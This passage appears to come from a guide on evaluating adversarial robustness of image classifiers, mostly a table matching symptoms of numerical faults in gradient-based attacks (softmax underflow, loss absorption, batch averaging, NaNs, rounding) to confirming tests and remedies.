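The leaderboard does not attribute any of these differences to numerical error. About a third of its 99 entries, including the neural level sets model, are marked "Unknown" in the column for potentially unreliable evaluations. The flag is therefore a reason to investigate a score, but its absence does not rule out a numerical fault.

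### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient is all zeros and the score is close to clean accuracy | Underflow in the softmax | Gaps exceed the underflow threshold; a margin loss has a nonzero gradient | Use a margin, log-odds or rescaled loss |
| Gradient is nonzero but the loss is exactly zero | Absorption of the true class's term | Weights on the logits do not add up to zero | Use the log-odds loss, or set the true class's weight to minus the sum of the others |
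| Gradient is zero under a margin loss too | Saturated or non-differentiable layer | Find the layer where the gradient disappears | Stabilise or approximate that layer's backward pass |
| ℓ2 attack barely moves the image while the ℓ∞ attack works | Constant added to the gradient's length | Measure the actual step length | Divide the gradient by its largest component before normalising |
| Score rises with batch size | Averaging the loss over the batch | Repeat with a summed loss | Sum the losses |
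| Rescaling lowers the score although gaps are small | Poor attack direction | Cross-entropy and log-odds give nearly equal scores | Combine several losses or target each wrong class |
| Score changes sharply when outputs contain NaN | Overflow or division by zero | Count invalid values in gradients, images and logits | Fix the calculation and rerun the affected images |
| Successful attacks fail after saving | Rounding to the saved format | Reload the images and classify them again | Search directly among images in that format |
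| Predictions differ between machines or batch sizes | Rounding near the decision boundary | Repeat the forward pass and compare the margins | Fix the software and order of operations, and report the range of scores |
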